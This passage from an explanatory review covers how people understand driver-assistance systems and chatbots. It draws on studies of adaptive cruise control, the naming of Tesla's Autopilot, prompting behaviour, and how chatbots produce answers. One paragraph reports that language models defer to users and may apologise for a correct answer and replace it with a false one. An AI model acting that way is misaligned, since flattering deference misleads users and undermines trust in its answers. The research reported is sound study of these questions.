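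Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that allowed hands-off driving without a warning, and it used a camera to check that drivers were looking ahead. But people who judged the systems by their names were most likely to think hands-off driving was safe with a different one, whose manual told drivers to hold the wheel.

Few of the survey's respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so their answers show what a name suggests to newcomers. Autopilot owners get a warning when they let go of the wheel, and presumably learn from it. The survey also did not ask about an unnamed system for comparison, and perhaps a quarter of drivers would think hands-off driving safe with any system that steers.

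Hillary Abraham and colleagues had asked a similar question in an online survey, *What's in a Name* (2017). People expected less automation from systems with "Cruise" in their names, which fits the low figure for Super Cruise. Names with "Assist" left them unsure whether the system assisted the driver or the driver assisted the system. This confusion is serious because the answer determines who is supposed to be watching the road.

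*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, examines how small differences in marketing and training change what people expect. Ninety drivers learned about the same real system under one of two invented names and then drove it. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* explains that some learned about "AutonoDrive", with training that stressed what it could do, and others about "DriveAssist", with training that stressed its limits. Nobody received false information, and the trainers withheld nothing that mattered for safety.

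Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does resemble real marketing, where a bold name usually comes with a brochure to match. Carney and colleagues cite it as one of several experiments in which using a system made people's beliefs more accurate, whatever they first believed.

### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, treated the naming of driver assistance as a matter of advertising law. From May 2021 Tesla's website described its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2023 the department filed accusations against the company's manufacturer and dealer licences, arguing that Tesla was advertising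 a self-driving car, which it did not sell. Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed in November to suspend both licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the decision on 16 December. The department accepted that the terms were misleading and illegal but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer's licence was suspended. (Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) gives 90 days.)

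On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and that its dealer's licence would not be suspended.

The department had to decide whether the words were misleading, so it did not need to show what any owner believed or whether anyone had crashed as a result. The sentence about "no action required" went much further than a name, so the IIHS survey, which asked about names, probably understates what people would have concluded from Tesla's website. New marketing in one state does little to change the beliefs of owners who bought their cars under the old terms.

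### Reading the dashboard

The dashboard can correct a driver's false impression on the road if the driver understands it. In a second study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. A car icon was green when the ACC detected a vehicle ahead and grey otherwise. A steering-wheel icon was green while the car was steering and grey when road conditions had made it stop steering. Half the volunteers had a short lesson on the icons first.

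Nearly everyone could tell when the ACC had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle. Most people, with or without the lesson, struggled when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect. Most of those without the lesson also had trouble telling that lane centring had stopped. Many who had the lesson noticed, but often couldn't say why it had stopped.

The lesson therefore only partly narrowed the gulf of evaluation. A driver who knows that grey means "not steering" can take the wheel in time, which matters most at that moment. If he also knew that the cause was missing lane lines, he could expect the system to stop steering again at the next stretch of worn paint. The volunteers were watching videos and answering questions about the icons, so they probably looked at them more closely than they would on a familiar road.

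### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, psychologists at Chemnitz University of Technology, tested what happens when drivers with different initial beliefs use the same system. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. Fifty-one people, in three matched groups of 17, read a description of an ACC system. One group read a correct description, another read an idealised one that left out the problems they would meet, and the third read one that included additional problems that would never occur. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, with an identical ACC.

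After using the system, all three groups had beliefs close to those of the correctly informed group. Drivers given the idealised account learned about the problems it had left out by running into them. Those given the exaggerated account gradually stopped believing in the problems that never came up.

The groups differed more in their trust in the system. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although the ACC failed for them as often as for anyone else. It also rose among the drivers given the exaggerated account, from a lower start, but fell throughout among those given the idealised account. Beggiato concluded that failures don't damage trust if drivers know about them in advance, so a maker who hides a system's limits gains a little trust at first and loses more later. But a driver who trusts a cruise control less after it has surprised him may have judged it correctly,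 so higher trust isn't necessarily safer.

The drivers also had a visual side task. Beggiato and Krems used how fast the drivers worked on it to measure how alert they were to trouble, assuming that a driver who expects a problem will look at the road. The correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when a difficult situation was developing. Those with the idealised account did so only after they had met that kind of situation once. Learning this way was harmless in the simulator, but on a motorway the first encounter could be with a stopped truck and end in a crash.

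### Ten drives on the same route

In a simulator, drivers face the problems that experimenters choose. For *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied drivers on real roads. Fifteen drivers who had never used ACC read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, then drove a test car over the same route ten times within two months.

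Learning, trust and acceptance all followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice produces the same proportional change, so most of the learning came in the first few drives. All three had levelled off by the fifth drive, after 185 km or about three and a half hours of driving.

However, the drivers tended to forget limits in the manual that they did not encounter on the road. Drivers in the simulator had also forgotten warnings about problems that never occurred. Forgetting was an improvement there because the warnings were false, but the limits in the manual were real. A driver who never encounters a problem cannot tell whether the warning was false or the problem is just rare.

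| What the driver starts with | Does the problem come up? | What happens to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| A true warning | Yes | It stays, and trust still grows |
| No warning of a real problem | Yes | He learns from the first encounter, and trust falls |
| A false warning | No | It fades |
| A true warning | No | It fades |
| No warning of a real problem | No | Nothing corrects him |

The last row is deduced from the others, and it describes most drivers who never open the manual. If a system fails to detect a stopped vehicle in its path once every 10,000 miles on average, an owner who uses it for 2,000 miles in six months has about an 82% chance of never encountering the failure. His confidence in the system will grow over those months, and his driving without a failure will be good evidence for it.

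Beggiato and colleagues therefore recommended that cars remind drivers of the system's limits from time to time, for example on the dashboard display. They did not test such reminders, and drivers who have learned to dismiss other messages may dismiss these too.

### Six months of ownership

*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) pointed out that many studies of ACC had used only people who had never driven with it. Carney and colleagues followed people who had just bought their first car with ACC. Thirty-seven owners stayed for the whole six months and took a test six times. The test had 20 true-or-false statements and three pictured situations, and owners rated their confidence in each true-or-false answer. Eight of the 23 questions covered what the system does, and the other 15 covered its limits.

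At the start, the owners correctly answered about 90% of the questions about what the system does, and they did not improve. Their score on questions about its limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, or from about 8.6 to 9.9 out of 15, a small gain that could be chance. Their confidence rose from 70.6% to 84.1%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Only the changes in knowledge and confidence can be compared, because the confidence scale counts "no confidence" as 25%.

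The researchers then used a statistical procedure to sort the owners into four groups by their knowledge and confidence at the end.

| Group at six months | Owners | Final score | Change in score | Final confidence | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew a lot, confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| Knew a lot, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
| Knew less, confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
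| Knew less, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The researchers worried most about the 12 owners who knew less but were confident. Over six months these owners became much more confident, but their answers did not improve. The road study would lead us to expect this, since they had presumably had many uneventful drives and few in which the system behaved differently than they expected.

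The changes in score need careful interpretation because the grouping procedure used the final scores, so people who happened to do well on the last test landed in the top groups and would tend to show a gain. The eight owners who improved most began at 62.5% (calculated from the table), almost exactly where the seven who ended up worst began. A test in the first week could not have distinguished the two groups, and Carney and colleagues could not say why some owners learned and others did not.

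### Does knowledge help when the system fails?

At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove the simulator, set up to copy a 2019 Toyota's ACC. In three events the system did not respond to an obstacle: the slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. Owners with higher test scores did not brake or steer any sooner.

Carney and colleagues attributed this to the small number of drivers. They combined the results with those of an earlier experiment. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies* describes that experiment, which used a screening questionnaire and different amounts of training to divide 78 drivers into groups with strong and weak mental models of ACC. In the combined data, people with higher scores reacted sooner in all three events. The new owners knew more than the weak group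 but less than the strong group. They reacted about as fast as the strong group to the drifting car but more slowly to the motorcycle.

The combined result is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the correlation comes from the gap between the two earlier groups, which also differed in experience and in how much training they had just received. Either difference could make a driver quicker. The result among the owners is a fairer test of whether knowledge from ordinary use helps, but 27 people are too few to settle the question. Experiments that assigned people to receive different information are more convincing. *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models*, a review of the ACC research by Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025), reports that drivers who had not heard that the system could fail took longer to respond to an imminent crash or were more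 likely to have one.

Drivers who notice a failure may still respond in an unexpected way. Aldugom and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nilsson and others in which the ACC accelerated when it should not have, and most drivers steered around the danger instead of braking. The reviewers suggest that people feel more in control of the steering when the car is managing the speed, and drivers seem to have kept to this division even after the ACC failed.

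### What owners believe

Owner surveys compare drivers' beliefs about a system with the capabilities described in its manual. The most striking result Aldugom and colleagues report is from a 2007 survey by Llaneras, in which 99% of ACC users did not know that the system failed to recognise stationary vehicles. If they had guessed between yes and no, about half would have been right. So either they shared a false belief, or the survey asked them to name the limits unprompted, and people often fail to recall things they would recognise. The systems in the survey are also nearly 20 years older than today's.

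DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) found that owners of driver assistance systems tended to overestimate what their systems could do and did not necessarily know more about them than non-owners. Among non-owners, those who knew more about the systems' limits trusted them less. Dickie and Boyle (2009) found high trust among all the ACC users they surveyed, including those who were unaware or unsure of its limits. The unaware and unsure drivers were more likely to use ACC on winding roads or when tired. Not knowing the limits may have led to this risky use, or careless people may be both less likely to read the manual and more likely to drive when tired.

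Reagan and colleagues (2022) found that buyers of new vehicles understood ACC better than buyers of used ones, and the reviewers think the seller's explanations may be part of the reason. Over time, more of these cars will belong to people who bought them used, perhaps without the manual.

### Hands-free driving and software updates

Newer systems, like Super Cruise before them, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads provided they keep looking ahead. If drivers look away for too long, the car warns them within seconds, so they are likely to learn that rule quickly. The car gives no such warning about a vehicle it has failed to detect. Drivers may therefore learn exactly what the car requires of them without learning what it can't do. This is an inference from studies of ACC. Aldugom and colleagues' 2025 review covers only ACC, and Carney and colleagues called for research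 on whether their results hold for other systems.

Carmakers can also change a car's behaviour through software updates. Moray had listed such changes as a source of error. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, drivers' beliefs improved because the ACC was identical on every drive. After an update, a limit that a driver learned from experience may be gone, or the car may fail in a situation it used to handle. Carney and colleagues noted that the owners they studied had different ACC systems, and that nobody knew how well an understanding of one carries over to another. An update raises the same question for an owner who keeps the same car.

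### From beliefs to crashes

The IIHS telephone survey measured how a system's name affected people who had mostly never used the system. Beggiato and Krems measured learning, but the problems drivers met on the road were scheduled in advance. Carney and colleagues studied owners in their own cars but couldn't control what the drivers encountered, and in their simulator the car passed through anything it hit. None of these studies measured crashes.

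A study of this size could not have done so. If drivers crash about once in 500,000 miles and the 37 owners each drove 6,000 miles in the six months, the researchers should have expected less than one crash in the total of 222,000 miles. To show reliably that drivers with better mental models crash a tenth less often, a researcher would need about 1,500 crashes in each group, which at that rate would take some 750 million miles of driving per group.

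ACC could also affect crashes in ways that don't involve false beliefs. Aldugom and colleagues found that most studies show drivers keeping a longer gap with ACC on, which should reduce crashes. But in a 2022 study by Monfort and others, drivers were above the speed limit 95% of the time with ACC and 77% without it. A fleet's crash rate could therefore rise or fall with ACC whether or not most of its drivers understand the system. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the knowledge of tens of thousands of owners and then follow their insurance claims for a year or more.

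## Interviews and observation: how non-experts think language models work

Researchers could check drivers' beliefs about cruise control against the owner's manual, but chatbots have no such standard. Researchers therefore need a short account of how chatbots work before they can call a user's belief wrong.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

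Suppose someone asks, "When does the library close on Thursday?" If the reply so far is "The library closes at", the most probable next tokens will be a typical library closing time. If the reply begins with "I", it may continue "don't have your library's hours". The model can produce either reply without checking a timetable.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the company sets by training. The company first trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. It then trains the model further on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of which replies are better. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

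Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a chatbot's information can be.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | In the library example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An imperfect, compressed record of the training text | Until the company changes the model | Usual closing times, perhaps this library's old ones |
| Context | The conversation, plus anything the program adds to it | Until it no longer fits or the chat ends | The timetable, if the user pastes it in |
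| The product's storage | Logs, documents, and notes from earlier chats | As long as somebody keeps them | A note of which town the user lives in |

Stored information can affect a reply only if the program copies it into the context. Tools work similarly. The model writes a request, such as a web search, the program carries it out and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. A chatbot can give this week's opening hours after a search, but without one it may guess just as fluently.

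### Testing the list of misconceptions

Lin uses this account to diagnose six folk theories. The first three are about where the output comes from: that a model is just autocomplete, that it gives the average of the internet, and that it repeats memorised text. The fourth is about memory and has two opposite versions, that the chatbot remembers everything about the user and that it remembers nothing. The fifth is that later training only adds a removable filter to a neutral model. The sixth also has two versions, that models think like humans and that they understand nothing.

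Lin acknowledges what each theory gets right. For example, the weights don't change during a chat, so in that sense the model learns nothing from it. But a user who concludes that the product remembers nothing has overlooked its storage. Lin would have people ask where the product keeps the information and who can reuse it, which is more useful than asking whether "it" remembers.

Lin's description of the machinery is standard, but some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He argues that a model connected to tools can do much more than the model alone, and cites GeneGPT, a system that lets a model query genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for what he calls models without tools. He says the predictor was unchanged, but the comparison involved several different models, and the system that scored 0.44, Microsoft's new Bing, could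 already search the web. Tools probably explain most of the gap, but this comparison can't isolate their effect.

Lin also criticises some crude beliefs that work well. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI system will likely have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this lumps together products with different rules for storing data. He is right, but an author who believes the warning will keep a confidential manuscript out of a chatbot, usually for good reason. The belief is too simple but leads to a sensible action, as the valve theory does when people turn down the thermostat at bedtime.

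The sixth misconception differs from the others because interviewers cannot mark answers about it right or wrong. Lin holds that current models lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but philosophers still dispute some of this. It is safer to judge users by what they expect the system to do.

Lin's paper makes an argument with examples but has no new data on users. It cites studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it and misunderstood what each kind of memory stores. We need observational studies to learn how such beliefs affect what people do.

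### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

The best-known of these studies took place before most people had used a chatbot. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions in plain English. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and was meant to talk an amateur cook through a recipe as a professional chef would. The researchers built a tool that let participants test new prompts on earlier conversations that had gone wrong.

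The participants did little of this systematic testing. They chatted with the bot until it did something they disliked, changed the instructions and chatted again. If a change worked once, they tended to consider the problem solved, and if it failed once, they tended to conclude that the model couldn't do what they wanted. Both conclusions are wrong for an instruction that works six times in ten, which will pass a single trial more often than not.

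They also drew on their experience of instructing other people, so they told the model what to do and were reluctant to show it examples of the conversation they wanted, although examples were one of the more effective ways to steer GPT-3. The mistake was reasonable, because a human assistant asked to be more encouraging doesn't usually need a sample script.

Ten people working on one task can show that such habits exist but not how common they are. The participants were also designing a chatbot for somebody else to use, which is harder than asking a chatbot a question. But the tool made systematic testing easy, so lack of opportunity doesn't explain why they neglected it.

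### What changed with stronger models

Companies now train models to follow plain instructions, so telling a model what to do is much less of a mistake than it was with GPT-3. But people still test their prompts unsystematically. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed 16 people who used chatbots to get help with software. Prompting guides commonly recommend breaking a task into steps, but only two of the 16 did this and got what they wanted. Participants called the guidelines unnecessary because they found it faster to keep revising their own prompts. The researchers compare this to the "active user paradox", in which people would save time by learning about a tool first but prefer to get on with the job.

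One participant found it easy to choose words because the system "was accepting anything I typed". He planned to check afterwards whether the answer was what he needed. Checking afterwards works for a menu command, which he can try at once, but less well for facts he doesn't know.

Wording still matters too, as it did for the man with the toast. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting research, describes prompting as a skill that can challenge even experienced users, but we can't tell from this general remark how much easier prompting has become.

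The larger change is in how people brief the model. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people hand over large, lengthy projects to a human and to an AI. Participants gave the human an aim and a general direction (the compass) and left the route open. They specified the work in detail for the AI (the railway tracks) to keep it from straying, because they thought current AI could not work out what they really meant, deal with ambiguity, decide which tasks mattered most or monitor its own progress.

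Petridis and colleagues attribute part of this to experience. Companies have tuned models to follow instructions, so users have learned to issue commands and expect the work to start immediately. For long projects, however, the participants wanted the system to think about the request and discuss what they meant before it began.

These participants seem to have made the opposite assumption to the Johnny participants, who expected the model to take instructions as a person would. But the two groups had different tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that people in general have changed their minds. The finding that people write detailed specifications also doesn't show that they need to. A specification that dictates every step also locks in any mistakes in the plan. Someone who learned to write this way with a weak model may continue long after it stops being necessary, because when a detailed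 brief works, they don't find out that a shorter one would have worked too.

### Search engine, database, person, calculator

Bill understood his thermostat by comparing it with a gas pedal, and chatbot users make similar comparisons. The four comparisons in the table cover most of the beliefs in these studies. Each is accurate for some products some of the time, which makes it hard to give up.

| A chatbot is like a... | When the comparison works | What it wrongly predicts |
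|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The product has searched the web and links to what it found | A few keywords are enough, and every statement comes from a real page |
| Database | The program has retrieved the right document | It will report "not found" if it has no record |
| Person | The user explains and corrects within one conversation | It will still know the correction next week, and can tell you why it made the mistake |
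| Calculator | The model writes a small program to do the sum, and the product runs it | It gives the same correct answer every time, or shows an error |

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for three articles about tidal power, and one of them doesn't exist. If she thinks of the chatbot as a search engine, she will probably assume that the publisher has moved the page and keep looking. If she thinks of it as a database, she may suspect one bad entry and trust the other two. If she thinks of it as a person, she may ask whether it is sure, but the reply comes from the same process as the first answer. Unless the system looks the article up, neither a confident "yes" nor an apology is much evidence that the article exists or doesn't. If she thinks of it as a calculator, she may check whether she typed the question correctly.

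A model without search can invent the title by following the usual wording of titles in that field. It could have invented the other two the same way, so she should look up all three.

The search-engine theory has the best evidence. In the 2024 study of software help, one participant said, "I think it works same as a search engine." Another typed keywords taken from the task and needed several rounds of clarification to get a relevant answer.

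In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Michelle Brachman and colleagues at a large technology company studied 24 of its staff using a chatbot that could carry out several steps to find information. According to the summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 of them described it in terms of search and nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. Many judged answers by simple signs such as length rather than by the credibility of the sources, and they were highly confident in some wrong answers.

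The 17 people who said the chatbot searched were not necessarily mistaken, since searching was its job. The mistake would be to think the answer was simply what the search had found, when a model had written it and could have misread the sources. Employees of a technology company probably know more about such systems than most people, which makes their confidence in wrong answers more worrying.

Specialists use the comparison too. *How to Ask the AI* explains that models "search their embedded knowledge" when they answer a prompt. This loose description does little harm among researchers, but a beginner could take it to mean that the model looks up stored facts. Lin points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not how sophisticated the speaker is.

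None of these studies counted how many people hold the database and calculator theories. Lin's examples include publishers' policies that warn about models copying large pieces of text, which suggests something like a store of documents. The table includes the calculator theory because a lifetime of using other computers would suggest it. A person could hold both theories without mentioning them in an interview.

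### When the chatbot seems like a person

The comparison with a person is the most complicated, because people can know it is false and still act on it. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who turned to chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. They collected 92 diary entries over two weeks and 75 chat transcripts, and interviewed each person.

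The participants' ideas about the technology were often nuanced and partly explained their trust in it. But the chatbots consistently wrote in a personal, positive and persuasive style, which seemed to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. These users would probably have done well on a test of their knowledge, but they didn't have it in mind when they needed it, like the pilot who could recite the rules of the automatic throttle and might still forget them during an abandoned take-off.

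People's theories of how a chatbot works show more clearly when it produces nonsense. Amon Rapp, Chiara Di Lodovico and Luigi Di Caro interviewed people about such replies in 2025. According to the summary in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people with a computer science background or a lot of experience with language models saw an unpredictable reply as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as the model acting on its own, found this uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general.

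Both groups could be misled. Someone who sees an ordinary software error may expect the same prompt to fail again in the same way, but it may not. Still, the experienced users had an explanation that let them continue, while the novices' only explanation was that something in the chatbot had decided to behave oddly. The study can't show that experience caused the difference, because people who find chatbots uncanny are less likely to become heavy users.

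Ammari and colleagues studied what students did with ChatGPT rather than what they said about it. Thirty-six undergraduates donated 10,536 messages from their ChatGPT histories, covering December 2022 to January 2024. The researchers sorted the messages into categories and tested which ones predicted that a student would return. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of returning the following week, stronger than any kind of successfully completed task. Signs of struggle, such as revising prompts or expressing frustration, predicted that a student would stop using ChatGPT.

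Their explanation is that students find it rewarding when the system acknowledges a failure and helps fix it. People apply social rules to computers without meaning to, and the rules about apologizing are among the most familiar. If this explanation is right, the students were responding to ChatGPT partly as they would to a person.

A simpler possibility is that the students who get apologies were already more likely to come back, since a student gets an apology only if he notices a mistake, complains and stays for the reply. Comparing one week with the next does not remove this difference between students.

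Whatever brings students back to ChatGPT, its apology is poor evidence about how it works. A person who apologises usually thinks he was wrong and will try not to repeat the mistake. Language models tend to defer to users even when the users are mistaken, so a chatbot may apologise for a correct answer and replace it with a false one. The correction also stays in the context of that chat, so the next chat starts without it unless the product stores it. The same logs show that refusals due to ChatGPT's limitations hurt students' use at least as much as outright errors did. Learning about a limit helps someone build a correct mental model, but these students seem to have experienced it mostly as a dead end.

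### Learning by trying things

People who make pictures with AI learn in much the same way. Like chatbots, most image generators take a request in ordinary words and give varying results. Liu and colleagues, whose research on artists and hobbyists came up earlier, first gave eight people about 45 minutes each with the image generator Leonardo AI. Most of them learned by clicking around. One, who made posters for his coffee shop, described his method as "all try and fail". Another did not understand half the terms on the screen, so she typed in the box that looked meant for typing.

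Trial and error is a good way to learn how a light switch works, but with an image generator it tends to give people rules of thumb that feel tested and may be worthless. A user who adds "dramatic lighting" to a prompt and gets a better picture can't tell whether the words helped or whether that attempt would have been better anyway. To find out, they would have to run both prompts several times, and people rarely do.

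A follow-up survey of 159 artists and hobbyists partly contradicted the interviews. Respondents' most popular way of learning was following other users' tutorials, with experimenting a close second. The eight interviewees had been given an unfamiliar tool and invited to explore it, which may explain why exploring looked so dominant in the interviews.

The researchers then designed simple visual explanations of how the AI interprets a prompt and tried them with 17 people. Even those who found the guidance helpful often preferred to experiment, because they felt instructions might limit their creativity. That preference is sensible for someone who is happy to be surprised by a picture, but it would be a poor one for someone who relies on a chatbot for facts.

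Designers can adapt a system to a user's false belief as well as teach the user. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that people held conflicting ideas about a conversational question-answering program, and that those with more valid ideas had more success. Adapting the program's behaviour to each user's expectations made conversations shorter, more successful and better liked. A chatbot could, for instance, treat a message of three keywords as a request for links. But this leaves the belief uncorrected, so the user will carry it to the next product.

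### What an agent can reach

A wrong belief about a chatbot usually leads to a bad answer, which the user may notice. With an agent, it can lead to an action, so the most important beliefs are about what the agent can open, change and send.

The programmer whom Sanchez and colleagues imagined, who relies on .gitignore to keep a coding agent away from his passwords, has a belief of this kind. But .gitignore applies only to the version-control software. A coding agent opens files with its own tools, usually with the programmer's permissions, so it can open a listed file unless its maker or the programmer has added a separate rule to prevent this.

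The programmer may even have seen evidence for his belief. Some widely used search tools skip the files listed in .gitignore by default, so he may watch the agent search the whole project and never mention the password file. Later a test fails because of a missing password, and the agent opens that file directly to find out why, which puts its contents in the agent's context. If the model runs on a company's servers, as most do, the next request sends those contents off his computer, and he may see no sign of a problem on the screen.

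This case is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how many programmers make the mistake. But the crew of Asiana 214 made the same kind of mistake when they were wrong about when an existing protection applied.

People also form beliefs about where their data goes when a chatbot connects to other services. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) identified four mental models of this from 21 interviews. Some concerned systems in which one company runs both the chatbot and the services, as Google does with Gemini, and others concerned chatbots such as ChatGPT that connect to other companies' services. People had simpler and more uniform ideas about the second kind, and they trusted it more and worried less. This is a little surprising, since it involves more companies. People may have worried less because they had thought less about how the parts were connected.

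Users can also misjudge what agents can do. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reviewed the advertised uses of 102 commercial agents and asked 31 people to try typical tasks on two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, a general-purpose agent. People were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities did not match what users thought they could do. The agents also lacked "meta-cognitive" abilities, which roughly means they could not keep track of what they knew or how the work was going. People who delegate to a colleague rely on the colleague to notice when a task is beyond him, so thinking of an agent as a person also creates a false expectation that it will do the same.

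That study used products from 2025, and both kinds of mismatch change as agents improve. A user who underestimates an agent's abilities wastes effort prescribing its every step, and one who underestimates what it can reach may leave passwords where it can find them.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

The samples are small, and none were random. In Brachman's study, 17 of 24 participants described the chatbot in terms of search. Even if they had been a random sample, the share of all people who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. Volpato and colleagues heard from 178 interested people, of whom 61 were eligible, 32 gave consent and 24 finished the study. Those who finished were mostly young, lived in British cities and were willing to discuss their emotional lives with researchers. Interviews with such groups are good for discovering that a belief exists,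 but the figures don't measure how common it is among the public.

An interviewer's questions can also suggest answers, as Kempton's did to Bill. Asking how ChatGPT finds its information implies that it looks things up, and asking what it remembers implies that it has a memory. What people say they want may also differ from what they do. In Brachman's study, 16 of the 24 participants said they wanted more detail about how the system reached its answers, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details it provided. The other five may have had trouble finding the details, or may have found it difficult to tell a researcher they weren't interested.

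Watching people at work reduces the problem. For *Chatbots for News Report January 2026* (2026), CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, asked people who used chatbots at least weekly to share their screens, think aloud and go back through old conversations. The participants generally trusted chatbots, though few knew much about how they work. The students' message logs reduce the problem further, because nobody was questioning the students as they wrote. But a log can't show whether a student types keywords because he thinks ChatGPT is a search engine or because he is in a hurry.

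The product may also change during a study. In the 13 months covered by the students' messages, OpenAI introduced a more capable model and gave subscribers a version that could search the web. A student who believed that ChatGPT could not look up the news was right in December 2022 but wrong about the paid version a year later. In February 2024, the month after the last message, the company began testing a feature that carried information from one chat to another. Students who had correctly learned that each conversation started afresh then had to unlearn it, although the empty text box looked much the same. To score a belief fairly, a researcher has to record which product the person used, with which settings, and on what date.

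## Prediction experiments: learning when a statistical system will be wrong

A chatbot user can be right about whether the product searches the web and still not know whether to believe its answer. Researchers test this second kind of knowledge by asking people to predict when a system will succeed and comparing their predictions with the results. A system's error boundary separates the cases it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats a person's understanding of this boundary as a mental model in its own right, because people use it to decide when to overrule the system.

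### Errors with no rule behind them

A pilot who is surprised when a 737 reverts from vertical-speed mode can look up the rule, which will hold on the next flight. But a language model's wrong answer comes from billions of weights acting together, and nobody can tell from those weights which other questions the model will get wrong.

Without a rule for predicting a system's errors, people rely on their own sense of what is hard, which can mislead them. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives examples from Llama-2, a 2023 language model. It correctly worked out how much of an extra $100 of income people would spend, but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle, but not in another with almost the same wording. Current models would probably get these questions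 right, but their remaining errors may not match human ideas of difficulty either.

Errors also look random when the user and the system have different information. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his pills, which isn't in the records, while the program may detect a trend in test results that the doctor has not noticed. The program can then be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to the doctor. Other mistakes occur because the designers kept the program simple, so it fits the general pattern but is wrong about some unusual patients.

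### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Lin distinguishes these probabilities from the particular reply a user sees, which a decoding policy produces from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks a token at random according to these new probabilities. A temperature T below 1 favours the likely tokens, and one above 1 evens out the chances. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and picks from those.

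Suppose a model without access to a timetable has written "The library closes at" and must choose the next token (the probabilities are invented).

| Decoding policy | "8" | "9" | "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (the model's own probabilities) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Top-p, with p = 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

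If the library closes at nine, greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer every time, while the other decoding policies are sometimes right by luck. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's answer is correct. A random choice early in a reply can also change everything after it, because the model continues from what it has already written.

Greedy decoding doesn't always remove the variation. Computers round as they add long lists of numbers, so the total can vary slightly with the order of the additions, which can depend on what other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can decide between them. The product around the model adds larger differences, since its hidden instructions, search results and stored notes can change between attempts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each account keeps its own memory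 and settings, so someone who switches between two accounts on one phone may get two answers to the same question.

The simulated sugar factory also had a random term, but it never changed output by more than 1,000 tons, whereas chance can turn a chatbot's right answer into a wrong one.

### What a few trials can show

Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and a new user tries it on five questions. If the trials are independent, the chance of five right answers is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%. About 41% of new users will see one mistake, and 26% will see two or more. One colleague could easily conclude that the tool is excellent, another that it is decent, and a third that it is unreliable. A tool that is right 99% of the time would give five right answers 95% of the time, so that result is only about three times as likely with the 99% tool as with the 80% tool.

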